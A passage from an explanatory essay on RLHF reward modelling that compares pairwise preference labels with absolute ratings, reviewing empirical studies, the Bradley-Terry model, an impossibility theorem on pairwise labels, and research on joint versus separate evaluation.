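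In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta gave a different reason, writing that they chose comparisons of two answers mainly to make the prompts as diverse as possible. They collected more than a million comparisons, on prompts the annotators wrote themselves. With a fixed budget, an annotator who reads two answers per prompt can cover more prompts than one who ranks nine. This is a good argument for pairs over long rankings, but it also favours ratings over pairs, because an annotator who rates one answer per prompt has even less to read and could cover more prompts.

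Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks chatbots, has the clearest practical case for comparisons. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that voting demands little of visitors and doesn't require them to share a scoring standard. The site can't train its visitors, and many may vote only once, which would leave too little data to correct for how harshly each one rates. Comparisons also suit a leaderboard, which only has to show which models are better. Companies that employ the same labellers for months have other ways to deal with differences in harshness.

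### Four kinds of reason

The reasons in these papers fall into four groups. Most are about convenience, and the published evidence for them rarely includes human ratings.

| Reason | Where it appears | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|
| People compare more consistently | Brochu and colleagues; Christiano and colleagues; Ziegler and colleagues | General works on judgment; informal trials without figures |
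| Comparisons save time or effort | Akrour and colleagues; Wilson and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues; Touvron and colleagues; Chiang and colleagues | Mostly arguments against demonstrations or about how many answers to show |
| Comparisons are easier to learn from | Christiano and colleagues | The test with perfect scores |
| The method and tools already exist | Rarely stated | Shared authors, formulas and software |

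The argument that people compare answers more consistently than they score them is the only argument for pairwise labels that depends on psychology. It came first in the work that shaped the field, but it rested on the researchers' own experience. That experience is still evidence, because people who spend weeks trying to collect usable labels learn things that a published experiment might miss, and two teams reported the same difficulty with scores. However, the teams had members in common, and a reader can't tell whether a better rating scale, clearer instructions or adjusting for how harshly each person rates would have solved the problem.

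Almost all of these papers cite savings in time and effort, but the savings differ. Choosing between two clips is easier than demonstrating a backflip, and choosing between two answers instead of ranking nine leaves time for more prompts. None of the papers reports how long the same people took to rate and to compare the same items, so they don't show that comparing is quicker than rating.

Pairwise labels are easier to learn from partly because the Bradley-Terry model gives a simple training objective that doesn't depend on any labeller's scale. The resulting scores have an arbitrary zero point, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread before using them. With comparisons, a developer doesn't have to decide, as they would with raw ratings, whether a 4 from one person equals a 4 from another, or whether the step from 3 to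 4 equals the step from 6 to 7.

Habit is harder to document, because researchers seldom give it as a reason. The overlap between the author lists and the growing set of tools that accept only comparisons both suggest that it played a part. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular method that trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Its formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model and needs a chosen answer and a rejected one. A team with ratings can still use the method by pairing a high-rated answer with a low-rated answer to the same prompt, but a team that collects comparisons can skip this step.

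### Evidence before and after the choice

Christiano and colleagues say they chose comparisons because consistent scores were hard to get. They present the test with perfect scores as a way to understand how using comparisons affects performance. On their account, they ran the test to check a choice they had already made for another reason. The result can help justify comparisons for robot tasks, but it was not why they adopted them.

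The 2017 paper also doesn't use the older research on human judgment in which Shah and colleagues found lower error with comparisons on several simple tasks, so that finding can't count as the published reason for pairwise labels. A developer could have used it to defend them, but would also have had to address the weaker parts of the evidence, including the corrected result for city distances and the information lost in every comparison.

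Specialists considered the question open in 2017. In a survey published that December, Wirth and colleagues agreed that numerical ratings like those used by Daniel and colleagues contain more information than a choice between two items, but thought it unclear whether people could convey the extra information reliably. They also described experiments by Kupcsik and colleagues in which combining comparisons with numerical scores improved performance, and called for more experiments with people on how to combine the two.

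The backflipping robot and InstructGPT show that pairwise labels contain enough information to train useful reward models, but they don't show whether ratings would have worked as well or better. To find out, a developer would have to collect both kinds of label from comparable labellers, with equal labelling time for each, and compare the resulting models.

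## Tests of ratings against comparisons on machine outputs

Several research teams have collected both ratings and comparisons of AI outputs, but they measured different things. Some measured agreement between labellers, while others trained a reward model on each format and checked its accuracy. A few then trained a system with each reward model, which tests most directly whether the format matters. Very few studies gave both formats equal labelling time.

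### Eight hundred translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, ran an early test that covered all three outcomes. They had two systems translate 400 German sentences from TED talks into English. To get clear differences in quality, they picked sentences whose two translations were similar in length but differed greatly in how closely they matched a human translation.

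Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). In the comparison task, 14 students judged the 400 pairs and could say that they had no preference. The researchers showed 200 translations twice in the rating task and 100 pairs twice in the comparison task, so they could also measure how often students agreed with their own earlier judgments.

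| Measure | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (alpha) | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, with each rater's scores standardised | 0.28 | – |
| Agreement with one's own earlier answers (alpha) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Reward model's correlation with translation quality | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Quality of the trained translation system (BLEU) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

The students agreed with one another about equally in the two formats. Standardising helped the ratings, which suggests that some students were stricter than others or used less of the scale. Self-agreement was higher for comparisons, but with so few students the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). The students also found comparing slightly easier, at 5.7 against 4.8 on a scale where 10 meant very easy. The choice of sentences should have helped the comparisons, since pairs with a wide gap in quality are easier to judge.

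Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence later described these results more strongly in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), writing that the common belief that comparisons are easier to judge "turned out to be false" for translation. They cited an alpha of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons. Those figures come from the 2018 study after the researchers had removed the least consistent raters, which left eight people in the rating task and five in the comparison task. When the researchers instead removed the items that people disagreed about most, alpha was slightly higher for comparisons, at 0.35 against 0.32. Overall, agreement seems to have been about the same in the two tasks.

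The reward models differed more. The researchers trained one on the standardised ratings and another on the comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model. They then compared each model's scores for 1,314 new translations with the number of edits needed to turn each translation into a human one. Neither model's scores matched the edit counts well, but the model trained on ratings did better.

This check probably favoured ratings because it mixed translations of many different sentences. Each human comparison was between two translations of the same sentence, so the comparisons could not teach a model whether a translation of one sentence was better than a translation of another, as ratings could.

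The last row of the table avoids this problem. Kreutzer and colleagues used each reward model to train a translation system and measured the result with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. The system started at 27.0. The reward model trained on ratings raised it to 28.1 and the one trained on comparisons raised it to 27.8, averaged over three training runs with very similar results. Both gains were small compared with the rise to 32.5 when a program scored every new translation against a human one.

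Ratings also did better than comparisons when the researchers trained reward models on labels that a program had calculated from human translations. The correlations were 0.26 for ratings and 0.13 for comparisons, and the trained systems scored 28.2 and 27.8. The researchers present their result as evidence that reliable labels make better reward models, but no people made these labels, so human reliability can't be the whole explanation. Christiano and colleagues found the reverse with perfect scores in their robot tasks. The results probably differ because translation scores have a fixed range.

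The study is small and old. Its reward models learned from only 1,000 ratings or 500 comparisons, supplemented by 90,000 automatically scored translations, and its translation system was far weaker than current ones. The researchers don't report how long either task took. Still, the results show that comparisons aren't automatically better than ratings for text, even when the pairs were chosen to differ clearly.

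### How translation contests changed format

Machine translation researchers had already faced this choice at their main annual contest, now called the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). At first, judges scored the fluency and accuracy of each translation on five-point scales. In 2007 the organisers found that judges agreed more when they ranked several translations of the same sentence, and soon dropped the scales.

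Ranking also had problems. Agreement stayed low, a ranking could not show whether even the best system was good, and the number of possible pairs grew with the square of the number of systems. In 2016 the organisers tried direct assessment alongside the rankings, with judges scoring one translation at a time from 0 to 100. The organisers standardised each judge's scores, and used repeated and deliberately damaged translations to catch careless judges. The two methods put the systems in nearly the same order, and direct assessment replaced ranking in 2017.

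The contest moved from ratings to rankings because judges agreed more when ranking, and went back to ratings once the organisers had a finer scale and a way to correct for how severe each judge was. These changes concerned the evaluation of whole systems, where errors in single judgments average out, but a reward model learns from the single judgments.

Song, Riley and colleagues returned to comparisons in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025). They had annotators mark the errors in one translation at a time, mark the errors in two translations side by side, or pick the better of two. Annotators agreed with each other more in both side-by-side versions, and all three versions produced consistent rankings of the systems. Marking errors side by side combines absolute rating with comparison, because annotators record each translation's errors separately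 but can refer to the other translation.

### When ratings and votes conflict

Bansal and colleagues compared ratings with votes on 500 pairs of chatbot answers and reported that the two disagreed about 60% of the time. If both formats recorded the same opinion, the answer with the higher rating would nearly always win the vote. The table gives the share of pairs with each combination of results.

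| | Vote tied | Vote for answer 1 | Vote for answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Answer 1 rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Answer 2 rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement comes from ties. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats picked opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, which is a third of the pairs in which both picked a winner. Overall, they agreed on 41% of pairs, not far above the 33% expected by chance given how often each result occurred.

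Some of this conflict would probably have appeared without any change of format. In the examples that Bansal and colleagues publish, different people did the rating and the voting. The researchers also found that one person's vote matched the majority vote of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Scoring the table the same way gives 63.1%, so switching format changed the result about as often as switching people did. The comparison is rough because labels that pool several people's answers should agree more often than one person does with a group.

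In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had the same annotators rate and compare answers. Each annotator saw a prompt with two answers, rated both on several five-point scales, and then said which was better and by how much. The strength of the preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the answers' helpfulness ratings. This design made a high correlation likely, since the annotators had just rated both answers and could see them side by side.

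Even so, the comparisons captured differences that the ratings missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Two answers can both deserve a 3 on a five-point scale even though one is better.

It is harder to tell which format was more reliable in that study. On a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more heavily, the helpfulness ratings scored 0.79, while the comparisons scored 0.49 raw and 0.88 after filtering. The researchers kept the three most similar judgments of each pair, dropped pairs where even those differed widely, and then dropped the 22% of pairs whose preferences averaged out to a tie. This removed the hardest cases, which would raise agreement in any format.

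### Reward models trained on each format

Wang and colleagues, mostly at the chip company NVIDIA, used the same data to train reward models on ratings and comparisons of the same answers. All the models started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The researchers tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score the better of two answers higher.

| Labels used in training | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
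|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Winner only | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Winner and strength of preference | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Ratings first, then winner and strength | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Ordinary pairwise labels, shown in the second row, had the lowest overall score. They did best on reasoning, where one answer is usually right and the other wrong, but worst on safety and on choosing between a good answer and a great one. RewardBench itself consists of comparisons, so any bias in the test should have favoured pairwise labels.

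The strength of preference made up most of the difference. With ordinary pairwise labels, the training penalty for a pair is

−log σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores for the winner and the loser, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Wang and colleagues multiplied this penalty by 1 if the winner was slightly better, 2 if it was better and 3 if it was much better. The effect is similar to showing the model a clear-cut pair three times as often as a close one. Another method, which pushed the two scores further apart when the preference was stronger, left the overall score at 91.5. The way a developer uses the strength of a preference can therefore matter as much as whether they collect it.

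Wang and colleagues concluded that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. The 0.3-point gap between ratings and graded comparisons supports that, since it is too small to mean much on a test of this size. The larger gap of 1.5 points between ratings and plain pairwise labels suggests that the usual practice of keeping only the winner lowered the score here, although each figure comes from one model.

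The combined model did best, perhaps because ratings show roughly how good each answer is and comparisons separate answers with equal ratings. But it also used two sets of labels, and the researchers don't say how long each took to collect. Their main results also don't show which format trains a better chatbot, because they used a version of the combined model for reinforcement learning.

Bansal and colleagues used their two reward models more simply. The Alpaca chatbot wrote 64 answers to each request, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. The chatbot never changed, so this tests the reward model and not a trained system. Judges then decided whether the chosen answer beat one from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the chatbot's win rate, according to human judges.

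| How judges evaluated the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing them | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By rating them | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Each reward model beat the other when the judges used the format it had learned from. But the 0.7-point gap in the second row is too small to mean much with 553 requests, so the model trained on comparisons won clearly when judges made comparisons and roughly tied when they gave ratings. This makes it hard to name a winner. A developer who both trains and evaluates with comparisons, as is common, may partly be measuring how well the training and evaluation formats match.

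The labels for these reward models came from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chatbot model, not from people. The comparisons cost $600 and the ratings $150, partly because there were 46,500 comparisons and only 24,600 ratings, and partly because the researchers requested each comparison twice, with the answers in both orders, to cancel any preference for either position. GPT-3.5 gave most answers a 5 or 6 out of 7, so 57% of pairs had equal ratings, which gave little information about which answer was better. If the researchers had spent $600 on ratings too, for instance by averaging several per answer, ratings might have closed the gap.

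### Thirty minutes with each format

White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the two formats equal labelling time. Twenty people with no experience of the tasks taught simulated robots to run, swim or do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips of one or two seconds and 30 minutes comparing pairs of such clips. The two sessions were in random order, with a break between them. The robots learned during the sessions and continued training afterwards.

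On average, people gave 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, so half an hour produced about 420 ratings or 260 comparisons. A comparison took about 60% longer than a rating, and the gap was widest for the running robot, where many pairs looked almost the same. But each comparison covered two clips, so people got through more clips per minute when comparing.

Ratings led to results similar to those from comparisons for the running robot and better ones for the swimmer. Both formats produced a backflip, and the researchers thought the best one from ratings looked more like what they wanted. Participants described rating as less demanding and frustrating, but they liked the two methods equally. One person preferred comparing because it was more challenging.

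This is better evidence about the choice developers face than a study that measures feedback by the number of labels, because developers pay for time. It is still weak evidence that ratings work better. Only seven people taught each of the running and swimming robots, and one person's ratings produced a running robot that failed badly. The researchers also report that ratings worked clearly better among the three most successful participants in each task, but selecting participants by their results can create a false difference. One of the researchers also did better with ratings, in a single attempt at each task.

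The ratings in this study had only two levels, good and bad, so each carried at most one bit of information, the same as a choice between two clips. In a separate test, with all ratings given by one of the researchers, scales with three to seven levels worked better than scales with two or eight. A finer scale might have helped the participants, unless it also slowed them down.

A rater's standards can drift as a robot improves. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) deal with this by letting the rating scale change. Early on, when nearly everything the robot does is bad, their method offers several grades of bad behaviour. Once better behaviour appears, the method merges those grades into one and adds new grades at the top.

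Their method also uses the order of the ratings rather than treating them as exact quantities. It takes one clip from each level of the scale, has the reward model rank the clips, and penalises ranks that differ from the human order. A rating of "good" therefore only has to mean better than "neutral", not better by a fixed amount. This resembles training on comparisons, but each label still covers a single clip.

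Kharyal and colleagues report that the method matches or beats earlier methods based on ratings and on comparisons. But the tests against comparison-based methods used simulated feedback. In their study with people, participants gave only ratings, which they found fairly easy. The results show that better training methods can make ratings more useful, but not that people rate more accurately than they compare. The method's theoretical guarantees assume that people make no mistakes when they assign a clip to a level.

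### Robot videos scored by an AI judge

Developers increasingly get labels from AI models, which can also give conflicting answers in the two formats. In August 2026, Wang, Zhan and colleagues, in *TrustRoboReward*, asked GPT-5-mini to score robot videos and answers to questions about them from 1 to 5, and also to compare the videos with each other and the answers with each other. In 20% of pairs, the item with the lower score won the comparison. Bansal and colleagues had found reversals in 9% of pairs with GPT-3.5, which called far more ties.

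The researchers trusted the comparisons and edited the scores to fit. Suppose the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two scores are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, and rounds up. The new scores, 1, 3, 3 and 5, no longer contradict the comparisons. The researchers prove that the averaging, before rounding, never moves the scores further from the truth overall. The proof assumes that the comparisons are correct, which is the point in dispute.

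The paper's evidence for trusting comparisons comes from 1,000 test items that people had also judged. A small reward model trained on both formats correlated with the human judgments at 0.55 when it compared items and 0.42 when it scored them. Every other model tested showed the same pattern. However, comparing and scoring are different tasks, so the two correlations may not be directly comparable. The finding is also about how an AI model gives its judgments, so it doesn't show that people are better at comparing than at scoring.

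Editing the scores made the reward model more consistent. Its scores and comparisons agreed in 72% of cases, up from 65% with unedited labels. Accuracy, averaged over the two formats, rose only from 77.1 to 78.0, and the editing may not have caused that gain. The researchers used the edited scores in an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which the model with unedited labels did not get. Without that stage, accuracy was 76.6.

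Wang and colleagues also used their reward model to guide a system that generates videos of robot tasks. Its videos won about 69% of 68 match-ups against videos guided by an earlier reward model trained only on scores. The two reward models also differed in their training data and methods, and the researchers didn't train one on comparisons alone. The experiment therefore supports collecting both scores and comparisons but can't show which contributed more.

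### Six ways to ask for an opinion

A study with people gives the clearest result against rating one item at a time. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, written in 2022 and released in 2026) tested six ways of giving feedback to a program that adjusts its output to suit one user. The 360 participants worked on either summaries of news articles or the colours of photographs. In each round, the program showed one or more versions, collected feedback and used it to choose the next ones. After the first few rounds, participants could stop whenever they were satisfied, up to a limit of 20 rounds.

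Some participants rated one version at a time with a slider, and others chose between two. The remaining groups saw several versions at once. They rated each with its own slider, ranked them with or without ties, or placed them in a ranking whose positions were labeled from "terrible" to "excellent". This last method combines rating and ranking, because people can leave gaps between items to show how far apart they are.

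People who rated single versions needed more rounds than people who chose between two, for both summaries and photographs. With photographs, the people giving single ratings also spent longer on each round. Choosing between two was the fastest method overall, and Ou and colleagues recommend it when speed matters most. They advise against single ratings for any task where one person judges a long series of items.

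For photographs, the ranking with gaps produced higher estimated satisfaction with the versions on screen than any of the five other methods. The results for summaries were less clear. On standard measures of overlap with a human-written summary, people who used the ranking with gaps did no better than people who rated single versions.

The experiment did not isolate the effect of the format, because the program used different algorithms to learn from ratings and from choices. The algorithms performed about equally well in the researchers' simulations, but they could still respond differently to human mistakes. The researchers measured labelling time rather than holding it constant, so a method that showed more versions per round also took more of people's time.

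The task also differs from labelling for a reward model, where a company can fix the set of chatbot answers in advance. Here, each person was looking for a version that suited their own taste, and the versions kept changing as the program learned, so each person's rating scale was likely to drift, as with the robot clips.

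## What a pairwise label leaves out

Even if a labeller chooses between two answers with perfect consistency, the label doesn't record how much better the winner is, whether either answer is acceptable, or how much the prompt matters compared with other prompts. The last omission is a problem when a change to a chatbot makes some answers better and others worse, because developers then have to decide whether the gains are worth the losses.

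### Two small wins and one serious loss

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give the example of two models whose answers differ on three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error that model B makes, while B's answers to the other two prompts are slightly better written. The table supplements their example with scores that raters might give on a 7-point scale.

| Prompt | Winner | Value of the improvement | Ratings of winner and loser |
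|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Model A | 100 | 7 and 1 |
| First minor prompt | Model B | 0.2 | 7 and 6 |
| Second minor prompt | Model B | 0.2 | 7 and 6 |

Model A is more valuable overall, by 100 to 0.4, but B wins two of the three comparisons. If a reward model learned a gap of 2 points from each label, it would score B higher by an average of (2 + 2 − 2) / 3, or about 0.67 points per prompt. Training would then favour B, even though it gives dangerous medical advice.

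The ratings correctly favour A in this case, by 6 points to 2. But a bounded scale limits how much a serious mistake can count. With ten minor prompts instead of two, B would lead by 10 points to 6, although the true values would still favour A by 100 to 2.

Pairwise labels alone don't determine how large the score gaps on one prompt should be relative to those on another. Multiplying the scores for the medical prompt by 100 would leave every winner the same but could change which model has the higher average. The arbitrary zero point of comparison scores doesn't cause this problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that the zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. But both models answer every prompt, so moving it changes their averages by the same amount.

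### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only pairwise labels can always find the model a developer would prefer, however many labels it has. They assume that the developer can rank all possible models without contradiction, that a tiny change in a model never causes a sudden jump in its rank (continuity), and that mixing two models with the same third model doesn't change their order (independence). Together, these assumptions are equivalent to giving every possible answer a value and preferring the model with the highest expected total across prompts. The ranking belongs to one developer, so the result doesn't depend on disagreement between people.

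The proof uses an example with two developers choosing between the same two models. They agree that model 1 is better on prompt A and model 2 is better on prompt B. The first developer cares more about prompt A and wants model 1, while the second cares more about prompt B and wants model 2. Their pairwise labels are identical, so any method that uses only those labels must choose the same model for both, and one developer gets the wrong model. This applies to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and to training with a separate reward model.

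The theorem shows that such mistakes are possible, not that they are common or serious. It also assumes that pairwise labels are the only source of information, which is no longer true if, for example, a developer gives medical prompts ten times as much weight.

Whitfill and Slocum tested whether trade-offs arise in practice by tracking 100 held-out examples while they trained a model with DPO. The average training penalty fell, but the penalty rose for 27% of the examples. Some of these increases may be trade-offs between prompts. Others could come from mistaken labels or from examples unlike the training data, so 27% is probably an overestimate of how often trade-offs occur.

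### Asking what an improvement is worth

Their solution is to ask labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgments on answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They imagined dividing a fixed budget across all the prompts but spent no real money. The researchers divided each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation to put all five labellers on a common scale.

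Money has an advantage over a rating scale because five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, while an answer rated 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as an answer rated 1. Whitfill and Slocum prove that training on willingness to pay would always find the best model if the labels were accurate and covered every pair of answers, and if an extra dollar were always worth the same to a labeller.

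The paper calls these labels cardinal, but they aren't absolute ratings. Each amount is the value of moving from one answer to another, so the labeller still makes a comparison, and the label doesn't show whether the better answer is acceptable. The paper therefore supports recording the strength of preferences, but not rating answers one at a time.

Two examples from the dataset suggest that the amounts of improvement are meaningful. For a question about common data structures, one answer listed several and the other was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the improvement had a value of 6.34. For a question about the term "nuclear family", both answers were accurate but one was more formal and informative, and the value was 0.13. The labellers estimated anecdotally that each judgment took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison.

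The researchers then trained one model on willingness to pay and another on plain comparisons, and used each to predict willingness to pay for new pairs. The first model's mean squared error was 56% lower, but the test favored it because it had been trained to predict the same quantity in the same units. Suppose three improvements are worth 1, 2 and 3. A model trained on comparisons might predict 3, 6 and 9, which gets every ratio right but has a total squared error of 56. A model that predicts 2 for all three has a total squared error of 2, even though it doesn't rank them. The description of the test doesn't mention rescaling the predictions, so some of the 56% reduction may only reflect a difference in units.

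Their next experiment is better evidence, because it asked labellers which whole model they preferred. In each of 401 cases, two models differed on three prompts. Training on willingness to pay favoured the model the labeller preferred in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for plain comparisons. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which willingness to pay was right in 44 and comparisons in 16. These overlap because either choice counted as right if the labeller had no preference. Comparisons still did well, so the problem in the theorem may be fairly uncommon when models differ on only a few prompts. The same labellers supplied both the amounts and the final verdicts, so the test shows that their judgments were consistent with each other, not that they were correct.

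In a simulation, an existing reward model supplied the "true" value of every answer. Training on the exact differences in value produced a chatbot with a 50% higher average reward than training only on which answer was better, and the advantage was largest for pairs with a big difference in value. No people made these labels, so this is an estimate of how much perfectly measured preference strength would help.

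The last experiment trained chatbots on the real labels.

| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer, all pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred answer, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred answer, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Preferred answer, substantive differences | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred answer, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
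| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

An AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged which pairs were important and which differences were substantive. Willingness to pay did better on important pairs and worse on style, which fits the theory. But both chatbots were close to 50% overall, and most gains were only a few percentage points. The paper describes the Arena-Hard result as almost 55% more wins, which amounts to about two extra wins per hundred. The experiments also didn't include ordinary ratings or a choice between "slightly better" and "much better", so they can't show whether asking about money works better than either.

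### What Bradley-Terry fitting recovers

A reward model trained on plain pairwise labels produces larger reward gaps for some pairs than for others, but in the Bradley-Terry model the size of a gap depends on how often people choose the winner, not on how strongly they prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice. If 99% of people choose the winner in both cases, both gaps are the natural logarithm of 99, or about 4.6.

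Most datasets don't contain these percentages, because they have only one label per pair. The winner of a pair could be the choice of 51% of people or 99%. The reward model has to estimate the share by generalising from similar pairs. If answers without spelling mistakes win 90% of the time across thousands of pairs, the model can learn a reward gap of about 2.2 for a spelling mistake. This estimate depends on which pairs the model treats as similar, and it still measures how predictable the choice is rather than how much it matters.

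There may also be no set of scores that fits the percentages. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the target of Bradley-Terry training is then the closest set of win probabilities that the model can produce. Closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. When the model doesn't fit, the scores therefore depend partly on which pairs the developer chose to label.

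Researchers ran a test with 16 artificial items in two versions, one where the true win probabilities fitted the Bradley-Terry model and one where they had altered the probabilities so that they didn't. With 128 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 6.9 percentage points in the first version and 10.2 in the second. With 131,072 comparisons, the errors were 2.8 and 6.6 points. The learned scores approached the same values in both versions, so more data made the scores more precise but could not remove the extra error.

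Pukdee and colleagues also state that win probabilities fit the model exactly when they match those produced by drawing each winner from a pool of good answers and, independently, each loser from a pool of bad ones. Pairs in which someone made the winner by editing the loser break this pattern, because the winner depends on the loser.

Disagreement between labellers can cause a different problem. Suppose that 60 labellers rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z and 40 rank them Y, Z, X. If every labeller compares every pair, the results are as follows.

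| Answer | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Y | 40 | – | 100 | 140 |
| Z | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

Most labellers prefer X to either alternative, but Bradley-Terry scores put Y first because it has the most wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives conditions under which these scores always rank answers by their Borda score, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. Ranking by Borda score favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers with strong support from a smaller group. In this example, everyone ranks Y first or second, while 40 people rank X last, so Y may be a sensible choice for a chatbot with many users.

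A developer can't tell from the fitted scores whether the labellers fall into groups with different preferences. A 60% vote for X over Y could mean that 60% of people firmly prefer X, or that everyone is nearly indifferent and picks X slightly more often. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise labels alone cannot identify the mixture of preferences in a group of labellers, and that identifying it takes rankings of at least three answers.

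Careless labelling can also distort the scores. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that if labellers pay the same limited attention to every pair, the gaps between scores shrink but the order stays the same. If they pay more attention to some pairs than others, the fitted scores can reverse the order they would have chosen after careful thought. Labels that reflect a consistent habit, such as always favouring familiar formats, can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so a good fit is not evidence that the labels are valid.

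### How seeing two items together changes a judgment

Comparisons can also change which qualities people notice. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews many experiments in which people preferred one option when they saw the options together (joint evaluation) and the other when they saw them one at a time (separate evaluation).

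In one study, students imagined hiring a programmer to write in a computer language called KY and said what salary they would pay. Some saw two candidates, and others saw only one of them.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| KY programs written in the last two years | 70 | 10 |
| Grade average, out of 5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Average salary when students saw both | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Average salary when students saw one | $26,800 | $32,700 |

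Hsee and colleagues explain such reversals with the evaluability hypothesis. The students knew what a good grade average was, but without a second candidate they had little idea whether 70 programs was a lot. Seeing both candidates made experience easier to judge, so it counted for more.

The students answered on the same scale in both conditions, so the scale can't explain the reversal. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, found the same pattern when 116 students priced second-hand music dictionaries. Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover than for an intact one with 10,000 entries, but students who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one. Both experiments used willingness to pay, the measure that Whitfill and Slocum recommend. How much people would pay for something therefore depends on what they see next to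 it, so asking them to price the improvement from one answer to another doesn't avoid the effects of joint evaluation.

Joint evaluation is sometimes clearly better. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one dinnerware set judged 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets side by side preferred the larger one, which makes sense because a buyer could throw away the broken pieces.

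In other cases, it is harder to tell which judgment is better. In one experiment about neighbours dividing money, 75% of people who compared two settlements preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for their neighbour to $500 each. When people rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Those who compared the settlements may have noticed the extra $100 for themselves, or they may have given too little weight to fairness. In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, Sunstein (2018) asks whether either way of evaluating is reliable. According to a post of the same name on the blog Conversable Economist, he rejects the assumption that comparing options must be more meaningful because it provides more context.

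Labellers usually see two chatbot answers side by side, but users often see only one. Comparison could make labels more valid by exposing a mistake, for instance if two answers give different dates and the labeller checks which is right. But it could also make them less valid by drawing attention to an extra paragraph whose absence a user reading only the shorter answer would never notice. In the Age of Empires example, the copying bothered some raters, but everyone who compared the answers chose the copied one for its detail. Six people's judgments of one prompt are weak evidence, but seeing the answers side by side could produce this pattern. The unanimous vote would make these labels look reliable even if the voters had overvalued detail.

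Raters may judge single answers better if they have reference points. Hsee and colleagues argue that people who know nothing about a test will judge scores of 590 and 610 about equally. If they know the average is 600, they will see 590 as bad and 610 as good. If they also know the best and worst possible scores, they can judge how good each one is. Showing raters examples of very good and very bad answers could help in the same way.

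### Recording more than the winner

The simplest remedy is to ask how much better the winner is. Lambert gives the example of a five-point scale that runs from A much better to B much better, with a tie in the middle. As he notes, early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale but reduced each answer to a winner before training the reward model. Meta used the strength of preference when training Llama 2 by adding a margin to the usual training penalty:

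−log σ(r₁ − r₂ − m)

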